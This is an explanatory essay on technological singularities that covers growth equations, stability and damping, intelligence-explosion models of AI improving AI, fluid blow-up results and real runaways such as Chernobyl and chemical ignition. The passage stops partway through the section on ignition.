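# Technological singularities: why stable systems seldom produce them, and whether automation could

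## What a singularity is, and what makes a system stable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. Most versions rest on a feedback loop in which better technology speeds up the work of making better technology. In recent versions, the technology is artificial intelligence (AI) and the work is AI research. In the narrower mathematical sense, a growing quantity has a singularity if the equation for its growth gives an infinite value at a finite date.

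A general argument against accounts of a singularity is that stable systems seldom run away, because damping (friction and similar losses), delay and scarce inputs hold growth back. On this view, runaways happen when the damping fails. Automation, in the economy at large or in AI research, might be such a case. Testing that requires definitions of "singularity" and "stable", and writers have used both words for several different things.

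### Three meanings of one word

The strictest sense of "singularity" is the mathematical one, called a "finite-time singularity", or "blow-up" for short. Its definition doesn't involve machines or intelligence. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, call blow-ups quite common in well-established models of nature. Their examples include the formation of black holes, micro-organisms gathering into fruiting bodies, and a coin spinning to rest on a table.

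In its second sense, the word means a point past which prediction fails. This use goes back to *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers credit the phrase to von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it popular. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" and tied it to the creation of minds greater than human ones. He said he would be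 surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030.

The third sense is the intelligence explosion, an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people could have a machine design a better machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form, which Vinge quotes at length. Suppose a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument gives a reason to expect a loop of machines designing better machines, but it doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each one takes to build. Those two quantities determine whether progress is fast, slow or eventually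 stops.

Something can be a singularity in one of the three senses without being one in the others. LessWrong's *Singularity*, a reference page on an online forum, uses the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of believers into three schools: accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). None of them requires a quantity to reach infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, Ord (2026) notes that Kurzweil preferred a growth equation that does not reach infinity in finite time, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. From here on, "singularity" without a qualifier means the mathematical sense.

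### Stability and feedback

A system is stable if it returns to its resting state, or to its steady path, after a small disturbance. A room with a thermostat is an example. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops from 20 °C to 17 °C, the heating comes on and warms the room back to 20 °C. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a change triggers a response that reduces the change.

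Stability only guarantees recovery from small disturbances. Suppose the house is heated by hot water and the owners go away during a hard frost with the boiler off. Once the house is well below freezing, the water in the pipes freezes and bursts them, and switching the thermostat back on won't warm the house. The range of starting points from which a system returns to its stable state is called its basin of attraction. This house's basin includes its condition on a chilly morning, but not its condition after a week of frost with the boiler off. A system can therefore recover from every ordinary shock for years and still fail to recover from a large one.

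Now put a microphone near its own loudspeaker. A cough enters the microphone, comes out of the loudspeaker louder, and enters the microphone again. This loop enlarges a change, which makes it positive feedback. Whether it runs away depends on the volume knob. If each trip round the loop returns nine-tenths of the sound that went in, the cough dies out and the system is stable, positive feedback and all. If each trip returns more than went in, the cough grows into a howl. (Each trip also takes a little time, the generation time of the loop.)

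Even the howl is not a singularity. If each trip through the amplifier multiplies the loudness by the same factor, the sound grows exponentially, which is fast but finite at every moment. In practice, it levels off when the amplifier reaches full power. To produce a singularity, feedback has to raise the percentage growth rate as the quantity grows.

### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the cases that economists and AI researchers argue about:

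dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that grows, such as a population, an economy's output or the efficiency of AI software. The left side is how fast A grows, k is a positive constant, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). The three regimes follow from this rate.

- With p below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets larger. A may still rise for ever, but more slowly than an exponential. At p = ½, for instance, it grows roughly as the square of time.
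- With p equal to 1, the growth rate stays at k whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth.
- With p above 1, the growth rate climbs as A climbs, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Any excess over 1 will do, however slight, as Johansen and Sornette point out.

Suppose a quantity is now growing at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. If p = 1, it doubles every 6.9 years forever. If p = 2, the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so the first doubling takes only 5 years and doubles the growth rate to 20 percent. The next doubling takes 2.5 years and the one after that 1.25. The series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite after 10 years.

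The general formula for the blow-up date, counted from today, when the quantity stands at A₀, is

T = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

The formula comes from adding up the time the quantity takes to climb each small step. A step dA takes dA divided by the quantity's speed, kA^p. Summing these times from A₀ to infinity gives a finite total when p is above 1, because the quantity crosses the upper steps so quickly, and an infinite total otherwise. The term kA₀^(p−1) is today's growth rate, so in the example T = 1/(1 × 0.10), or 10 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the timing of such blow-ups in AI research, uses the same formula with different symbols.

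The same starting rate of 10 percent leads to very different futures as p varies:

| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | year 100 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | year 10 |

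Of the rows for p = 1 and p = 1.1, only the second describes a curve that ends in a singularity. Yet over the first doubling the two curves differ by about three months in seven years, and few real records are clean enough to show that difference.

Growth is called super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. In the equation above, super-exponential growth and blow-up always go together, which has encouraged people to treat them as the same thing. Ord shows that they go together there only because the equation raises A to a power. If the speed of growth is A × log(A) instead, the growth rate still rises without limit, but the sum of the times is infinite, so there is no blow-up date. Ord also gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. Its growth is super-exponential, but it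 stays finite at every date. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence for a singularity.

### Where the model stops

No physical quantity reaches infinity. In the example with p = 2, the quantity is ten times its starting value after 9 years, a hundred times after 9.9 years and a thousand times after 9.99 years. At that point the singularity is less than four days away, and the next doubling has to happen in under two days. Long before that, something the equation left out, such as the time it takes to build a machine or the supply of power, must start to limit growth.

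People who work with these models generally accept this. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* discusses a model of automated AI research and reports that the researchers who built that model interpret the blow-up as the point where it breaks down. Johansen and Sornette call singularities mathematical idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime. Even the best-known forecast of this type, a 1960 fit to world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, is more useful as a sign that the trend had to break than as a prediction for that date.

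A toy called Euler's disk shows how close a real system can come to a singularity. It is a heavy metal disc that wobbles on a smooth surface, faster and faster as it sinks. Moffatt (2000), in *Euler's disk and its finite-time singularity*, analysed it with equations in which the rate of wobble becomes infinite after about 100 seconds. The real disc follows these equations until the last few milliseconds, when it departs from them and the rate stays finite. Leine (2009), in *Measurements of the finite time singularity of the Euler disk*, describes how the pitch of the ringing climbs steeply before the sound suddenly stops.

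The disc also shows that damping can drive a blow-up. Without friction and vibration it would spin for ever, according to Physics World's *The physics of a spinning coin*; it speeds up because it is losing energy. Moffatt attributed the loss to the thin layer of air under the disc. Science News' *Spinning to a Rolling Stop* reports that rolling friction probably plays a part too, since a ring, which meets much less air drag, collapses with the same rattle. Whichever dominates, friction damps the disc's energy while the rate of wobble climbs faster and faster. Stability therefore has to be judged separately for each quantity, because one part of a system can be stable while another is not.

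The choice of measure can even produce an infinity when the underlying change is not dramatic. In Ord's example, when a machine becomes perfectly reliable, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it does correctly only rises to 100 percent.

Every such model fails at some point, so its practical importance depends on how much the quantity grows first. Suppose the quantity in the ten-year example reaches a limit when it has doubled. The model then fails in year 5, and growth never exceeds 20 percent a year. If the limit is a thousand times the starting value, the model holds for all but the last four days and describes an upheaval. Ord makes the same point about AI: a model that fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of capability if the ceiling is high enough. Finding the ceiling takes evidence about the particular system, because the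 mathematics of the blow-up doesn't determine it.

### What "stable" means for an economy

Economists call growth stable when its rate keeps returning to the same value. Output itself can keep rising, whereas a thermostat holds the temperature constant. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply output almost twentyfold. In a recession, which is a disturbance to this system, growth turns negative for a year or two and then returns to its usual rate, even if the economy never makes up the lost output.

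An economy can move from one steady growth path to a faster one without heading for a singularity. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek, lists a permanent move to a higher growth rate as one possible effect of AI. The Industrial Revolution brought such a change when growth rose from near zero to over 2 percent. The survey distinguishes this from two kinds of explosion, using labels from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, and only this type is a singularity in the strict sense.

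Steady growth needs explaining because, in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, it requires p to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Ord summarises the explanation Jones offered in 1995. New ideas get harder to find, which by itself would slow growth, but better technology has also supported a growing population, and so more people to look for ideas. Steady growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Once machines can do the research and multiply faster than people, there is no obvious reason for growth to settle at the old rate.

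## How damping and delay prevent runaway growth, and when they fail

An economy that has returned to roughly 2 percent growth after every recession for 150 years looks like a stable system. That record is reassuring only to the extent that it is evidence of how the economy would behave once machines start doing research.

The claim that stable systems seldom run away is partly true by definition, since a system in the basin of attraction of a stable state returns to that state and so can't grow without limit. The claim also assumes that the systems that exist tend to be stable, which could be false. Bridges that sway too much in the wind fall down and badly made boilers burst, so those still in use tend to have good damping. By this argument, anything that has lasted a long time probably did so because something in it shrinks disturbances.

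### What a record of survival proves

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described this kind of selection in a talk in Cambridge on 11 February 1873, the *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. His example was gun-cotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with acid. Nobody knew exactly what would set it off, but according to Maxwell, chemists cared less about predicting that than about finding a variety which, under given conditions, "has never yet exploded". They ran their trials long enough to cover slight irregularities in manufacture and storage.

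Such a record is evidence about the disturbances in it. Suppose a house has stood through 100 storms. If each storm had a 3 percent chance of destroying the house, it would have had only about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all, so the true risk per storm is probably lower. But the storm record doesn't show whether the house would survive the region's first earthquake, because a house that would collapse in any earthquake and one that would survive them all can have the same record.

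The argument is weaker still for a whole economy. Chemists had many batches of gun-cotton and could reject the bad ones, but there is only one world economy, so we can't compare it with others to see which kinds last.

A system's survival so far is some evidence that it will withstand new disturbances, because some damping works whatever the cause. A fuse melts when the current gets too high, whether the fault is in the kettle or in the wiring. The strength of this evidence depends on what kept the system steady and whether the new disturbance leaves that in place. Automated research would remove the limit that human population growth put on the number of researchers, so a century and a half of steady growth under that limit is poor evidence about growth without it.

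### Maxwell's singular points

Maxwell's gun-cotton example is part of a longer argument about whether physics favours determinism over free will. He called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable when such a change may make a finite difference in a finite time. He called the places where this instability occurs "singular points".

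His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest and a spore that blights a potato crop. In each case, the system stores energy that it cannot release until it reaches a certain configuration. Getting it there may take very little work, and the amount of work bears no fixed proportion to the energy released.

Maxwell used "singular points" to mean instabilities, where tiny causes have large effects, not points where quantities reach infinity. The rock in his example stops when it reaches the valley. His usage is closer to the sense of "singularity" in which prediction fails, because someone who knows the present only approximately can't say what will happen at a singular point.

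The essay gives some support to both sides of the question. Maxwell held that singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable fraction of the ordinary course of events, which suggests that singularities are rare. But he also expected their number to rise very rapidly with the number of variables in a system: "the higher the rank, the more of them". He did not prove this, but if he was right, an economy or a research programme should have far more of these points than a rock on a hill.

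### An equation with a threshold

A rock near the edge of a slope has a simple mathematical counterpart:

dx/dt = −x + x²

Here x is the size of a disturbance, and 0 is the resting state. The term −x is damping, which on its own would shrink any disturbance towards zero, and the term x² is positive feedback. Damping is stronger when x is below 1, because x² is then smaller than x, and feedback is stronger when x is above 1. The two balance at exactly 1, but any small change in x upsets the balance. The basin of attraction of the resting state therefore contains every starting point below 1.

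Two starting points on either side of the threshold have very different futures:

| Time | Starting from 0.9 | Starting from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.05 |
| 2.3 | 0.47 | 10.7 |
| 2.39 | 0.45 | 127 |
| 5 | 0.06 | – |

As with the power-law equation, adding up the times dx/(x² − x) from a starting point x₀ to infinity gives the blow-up time, which here is ln(x₀/(x₀ − 1)). For x₀ = 1.1, that is ln 11, or about 2.4.

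Damping still slows growth on the runaway side. Without it, x would go from 1.1 to infinity by time 0.91, less than half the time it takes with damping. Damping fails to stop the runaway because it grows in proportion to x, while the feedback grows in proportion to x².

Stronger damping can keep runaway growth finite. Subtracting a further 0.01x³ makes little difference at first, since the term is only 0.01 when x is 1. A system that starts at 1.1 still leaves its old stable state for good, but x now levels off at about 99, where damping balances the feedback. Ord models a ceiling on AI capability in much the same way, with a damping term that is negligible at first and dominates later.

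### Three exits from stability

The simplest way out of the basin is a large push. If something moves x from 0 to 1.1 in one go, the system will not recover, although nothing about its internal workings has changed. It could have recovered from a thousand earlier pushes of 0.9. (A spark that ignites a gas is a push of this sort.)

The threshold can also move. If the damping is −ax, where a is its strength, the threshold lies at x = a. If a drifts from 1 to 0.4 over many years, a push of 0.5, which used to be harmless, will start a runaway. If a reaches zero, any positive push will start one, however small. x may stay at 0 throughout the drift, but the system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly. A very small disturbance halves in 0.69/a units of time, so recovery takes ten times as long at a = 0.1 as at a = 1. An observer could therefore detect the drift by timing recoveries, but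 not by only checking that the system is at rest.

Automation fits best with another exit, a newly added loop. Imagine two industries of sizes x and y, each of which would shrink away if left alone, from any starting size. Now let each one supply the other with better tools, so that the growth of each gains a term xy:

dx/dt = −x + xy
dy/dt = −y + xy

If both industries start at the same size, they stay equal, and each follows the equation x′ = −x + x². If they start at 1.1, both reach infinity at time ln 11, or about 2.4. Neither industry has become less stable by itself, so years of data on each one alone would not show the danger.

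Models of growth contain loops of this sort. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, cites an economic model in which factors of production can create a singularity together but not separately. In Kendiukhov's own model, the loop begins when AI's capability, A, passes the human level. Until then, people design AI, and A grows exponentially because human intelligence stays constant. Afterwards, AI does the engineering, and A follows dA/dt = kA², which reaches infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov measured A by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and assumed that the human level was 100 times higher. On these assumptions, exponential growth lasts about ten years and the singularity comes 2.2 years later.

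Kendiukhov presents those numbers as an illustration, and processor performance is a crude stand-in for intelligence. But whatever law we propose for the later period, some value of k will reproduce today's growth rate, so we cannot tell from the present trend which law will hold. A gradual handover from people to machines would give better evidence, because growth would begin to speed up before the crossing.

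### Which growth laws reach infinity

Ord uses the same sum of small steps as a general test. Let the speed of growth be any function f(A), positive at every level from today's upwards. The time to infinity is

T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A has a singularity only if this integral is finite. A growth rate of A log(A) rises faster than A but more slowly than A^p for any p > 1. It produces no singularity, because the integral of 1/(A log(A)) is log(log(A)), which increases extremely slowly but without limit. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

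How much practical difference this makes is clear from the times that a quantity starting at 10 would need under four laws, with the constant k set to 1:

| Speed of growth | From 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ | From 10 to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | never |
| A ln(A) | 4.6 | never |
| A (ln(A))² | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| A² | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a quantity A grows at the rate A ln(A), it rises from 10 to 10^100 in 4.6 units of time, and to 10^10,000 in another 4.6. Any physical limit would stop the growth long before then, so the absence of a singularity does little to protect people living through it.

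Ord gives one way such a law could arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying their number by their productivity gives A log(A). He considers the range that permits this kind of growth narrow, since even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it.

The test depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range, so they can't settle whether a singularity is coming. Suppose growth follows A² until A reaches one million and follows A, suitably scaled, from then on. Every measurement below a million would give a growth exponent of 2, but there would be no blow-up. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against.

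Plotting the logarithm of a capability instead of the capability itself may turn a super-exponential curve into an exponential one, but it does not remove a singularity. If the capability passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

### How long each round takes

Those equations treat feedback as continuous, but every real loop takes some time to complete a cycle, called its generation time. Ord notes that when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps about a tenth of a second apart. When the loop consists of designing, training and deploying a new AI system, each cycle may take months.

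Growth measured in rounds rather than hours cannot produce a singularity. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however steeply the gains increase. The rule f(A) = A², under which A becomes infinite in finite time when time is continuous, gives doubly exponential growth in rounds.

The rounds then have to go on a calendar. Write Tₙ for the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ for the gain in that round. Ord proves that A has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold together:

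- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … adds up without limit.

If the rounds take an infinite total time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, A passes every level within a finite time.

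Success on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. Ord compares a loop whose gains rise extremely fast while its generation time shrinks as 1/n with another whose gains shrink as 1/n while its generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01. Only the second has a singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, while the same series with each denominator raised to the power 1.01 has a finite sum. The second loop therefore completes infinitely many generations in a finite time, and the first does not. A falling doubling time for A is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. In a loop with a fixed round of one year, A might grow 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold, so that its doubling time falls towards zero, and still be finite at every date.

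The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff provided the classic example in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals through human effort. Suppose AIs running on the computers take over the work. Each time the hardware doubles in speed, they think twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then ½, ¼ and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so the singularity comes at the end of year 4.

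Now add a single restriction, that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, and then ¼ year every time. The effect on speed, with today's speed as 1, is this:

| End of year | Doubling every 2 years | Solomonoff's loop | With a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
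| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 537 million |

The floor removes the singularity and leaves growth of 16-fold a year. The final rate depends on the floor's length. A one-year floor would leave a doubling every year, and a one-month floor would leave growth of 4,096-fold a year.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later calculated how little the loop must accelerate to produce a singularity if rounds have no minimum time. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as those of the first, the rounds take 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … units of time, or about 1.64 in total. If they are only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 rounds to exceed 10. Moravec's exact threshold is just above n and matches the one in Ord's test. Kendiukhov notes that Moravec thought the assumptions that lead to a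 singularity were too optimistic.

Ord thinks generation time is particularly likely to have a minimum. The feedback loops that could contribute to AI progress take anywhere from decades (inventing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips) to months (improving how laboratories train a model) to seconds (rewriting the software around a finished model). The fast loops already exist, but each affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. If generation time approaches a minimum while each round still multiplies A by a fixed factor, growth speeds up for a while, settles into exponential growth at a higher rate, then flattens as A nears its ceiling.

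A fixed delay in a continuous equation has the same effect as a floor. Suppose how fast A grows today depends on its value one year ago. Growth over the coming year then depends only on values from the past year, which are all finite, so A cannot reach infinity within that year. The same reasoning applies to every later year. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that, in a model of automated research, any fixed lag before improvements take effect, however short, prevents a blow-up. Growth is still doubly exponential, with the logarithm of A multiplied by a constant factor over each lag.

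Randomness offers no such protection. In the same paper's model with improvements arriving at random moments, blow-up is certain when p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, exactly as in the equation without chance, and only its date becomes uncertain. However, every improvement in that model is positive, so the result doesn't cover research programmes that suffer setbacks.

These results rule out infinite growth but provide little evidence about safety. Ord himself warns that AI research running at a steady ten times its human pace would make a decade of progress each year, without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve.

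Delay can also weaken damping. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, you might turn the tap towards hot, feel no change, turn it further, and then get scalded. Suppose a controller corrects an error at a rate of 100 percent a minute but works from old readings. If the readings are less than about 1.57 minutes old, the error dies away. If they are older, each correction overshoots by more than the last. So although delays in producing better AI slow a runaway, delays in the controls meant to restrain it make those controls less reliable.

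### Damping in a fluid

A mathematical result from September 2026 bears on a stronger version of the claim, that enough damping guarantees smooth behaviour. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Their damping comes from viscosity, a fluid's resistance to motion, which is much higher in honey than in water. As Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains, viscosity smooths out irregularities in a flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this is enough to prevent a singularity in three dimensions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

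On 8 September, the AI company OpenAI published a proof from one of its internal systems that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The theorem covers every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. The fluid's energy stays below a fixed limit, but its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. According to Mint, the solution has a vortex that spirals in towards a centre point and stretches along its axis.

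A rough calculation shows how a fluid's speed can become infinite while its energy does not. A whirl of width L has mass proportional to L³, so if its fluid moves at speed v, its energy is proportional to v²L³. If the whirl halves in width while its speed doubles, its energy falls by half. Viscosity smears out a whirl of half the width in a quarter of the time, but the fluid also crosses it in a quarter of the time, so the damping never becomes stronger relative to the motion. If each halving takes a quarter as long as the one before, the times 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … add up to 4/3, so infinitely many halvings fit into a finite time, as in Ord's theorem. OpenAI's vortex shrinks at a matching rate. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the width of its core at the central plane is proportional to the square root of the time remaining.

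The equations can behave like this because they contain no smallest length or shortest time. Real water is made of molecules, which set a lower limit on both.

The outside force is the assumption that matters most for the claim about damping. OpenAI's fluid runs away because a force pushes it in a pattern that OpenAI's system constructed for the purpose. Clay's statement of the problem allows this, since two of its four routes to the prize involve showing that a fluid can break down under a smooth force. The other two require a proof that the flow stays smooth forever without a force, and the September result did not address them. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI also announced a singularity without a force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. As of that month, then, the claimed blow-up without a force applied only to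 a fluid without damping.

A 79-page paper posted on 20 November would, if correct, remove even that difference. In it, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic argue that a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that they had not released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the argument. The newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that the data were still missing.

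The September proof is better supported. It includes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in it. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the right one. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, still refers to "claims" and defends an unhurried evaluation. Clay will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and is generally accepted. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the money.

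If the September proof stands, no amount of viscosity guarantees that a fluid will flow smoothly under every smooth force. The proof does not show how often a force that produces a singularity would arise by accident. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds that a singularity in a fluid differs in kind from one in AI research, so the proof is not evidence that a research loop would blow up.

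## Observed runaways: reactors, ignition, hyperinflation and the 2010 Flash Crash

OpenAI's fluid runs away only under a specially constructed force. Other runaways have happened without anybody intending them, and some have left detailed records.

### Nuclear reactors

Each uranium nucleus that splits in a reactor releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power falls when k is below 1, holds steady when k is exactly 1, and grows when k is above 1. To run a reactor steadily, operators keep k at 1 by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, in and out of the core.

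This looks very hard to control, because a neutron may cause the next split after only a ten-thousandth of a second. At k = 1.001, each generation is 0.1 percent larger than the last, but there are 10,000 generations in a second. In an example from BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, the power grows 2.72-fold every tenth of a second. A reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts after one second if nothing held it back.

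Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons are released late. About 0.65 percent of those from uranium-235 come from radioactive fragments of the split nuclei, which take 12.8 seconds on average to release them. The average generation time is therefore 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8, or about 0.083 seconds, more than 800 times longer than without the late neutrons. *Lecture 17 notes*, from a reactor course at Brigham Young University, use this average to get a growth time of 83 seconds at k = 1.001. At that rate, the power rises by 1.2 percent in one second.

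The late neutrons slow the reaction only as long as it needs them. Once k exceeds 1 by more than 0.0065, the neutrons that appear immediately can sustain the growth on their own, and engineers call the reactor "prompt critical". The standard equations for one group of delayed neutrons, with the same figures as above, give these growth times:

| Multiplication factor k | Time for power to grow 2.72-fold |
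|---|---|
| 1.001 | 70 seconds |
| 1.003 | 15 seconds |
| 1.005 | 4 seconds |
| 1.006 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 0.1 seconds |

(The first row is lower than BYU's 83 seconds because a simple average slightly overstates the delay.) The growth time shrinks smoothly across the second threshold, and *Stable Period Equation*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, stresses that neutrons do not suddenly behave differently there. But an operator who has time to respond when the growth time is 70 seconds has none when it is a tenth of a second.

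With k fixed, the growth is exponential, so even a prompt-critical reactor has no singularity. In practice, k changes as the reactor heats up, and in most designs it falls, partly because the uranium-238 in hot fuel captures more neutrons before they can cause fission. This negative feedback can be strong enough to end a runaway by itself. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency describes how operators deliberately push small research reactors called TRIGAs past prompt critical. The specially designed fuel heats up and brings k back below 1 within a fraction of a second.

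If heat raised k instead, the growth rate would rise with power. In the simplest case, where k − 1 is proportional to power, the growth exponent is 2 and the equation's solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

The Soviet RBMK design, used at Chernobyl, reversed part of the usual feedback. An RBMK slows its neutrons with graphite and cools its fuel with water, which also absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam that replaces it absorbs fewer neutrons, and k rises. The size of this effect depends on the state of the core, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. Losing all the coolant would have lowered k with fresh fuel, but after long operation it would have raised k by four to five times the share of delayed neutrons, enough to take a steady reactor far past prompt critical.

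In normal operation, the other effects of heat outweighed the effect of steam, so the total feedback stayed negative. On the night of 26 April 1986, while preparing to test a turbine, the operators took the reactor outside that safe range. They had meant to run it at 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30, and they could raise it only to about 200, because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. They withdrew control rods to compensate. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the remaining margin at the equivalent of 8 rods, against a permitted minimum of 15. With so few rods in the core, the steam effect came to outweigh the others, and the total feedback became positive.

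The operators probably didn't know the margin at the critical time. The instruments for calculating it were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle of measurements. The operators thought of the margin mainly as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that it also affected whether the feedback was positive or negative.

The emergency shutdown then probably made things worse. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, which raised k there before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer told other plants that he would correct it but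 never did.

Nobody knows for certain what started the final surge. The IAEA's advisory group thought that slowing pumps had increased the steam and that the rods were probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the power had not risen while the pumps slowed, because the automatic regulator had compensated. Whichever account is right, the reactor had become so unstable that several different faults could have destroyed it.

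The destruction of the core ended the runaway. According to the IAEA, engineers later restored some of the missing damping in the remaining reactors of this type. They put up to 90 extra absorbers into each core, used more highly enriched fuel and made the emergency rods faster.

### Ignition

Fuel reacts slowly with air long before it catches fire. The reaction gives off heat, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the surroundings carry the heat away. In 1928 the Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov described the balance between these processes. In its usual simplified form, it is

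dθ/dt = δe^θ − θ

Here θ measures how much hotter the fuel is than its surroundings. For a gas at 227 °C with a typical sensitivity to heat, θ = 1 means about 14 °C hotter. The term δe^θ is the heating and −θ is the cooling. The parameter δ compares the heat that the reaction produces at the temperature of the surroundings with how easily heat escapes. One unit of time is how long the fuel would take to lose 63 percent of its excess temperature if the reaction stopped.

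The temperature can settle only where heating equals cooling, at δ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side rises to a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.368, at θ = 1 and then falls. If δ is larger than 1/e, the fuel heats faster than it cools at every temperature, and no steady state exists. The change at this value is abrupt:

| δ | What happens to fuel that starts at the temperature of its surroundings |
|---|---|
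| 0.30 | settles at θ = 0.49 |
| 0.36 | settles at θ = 0.81 |
| 0.37 | reaches infinity after 55 units of time |
| 0.40 | reaches infinity after 12 units |
| 1.00 | reaches infinity after 1.4 units |

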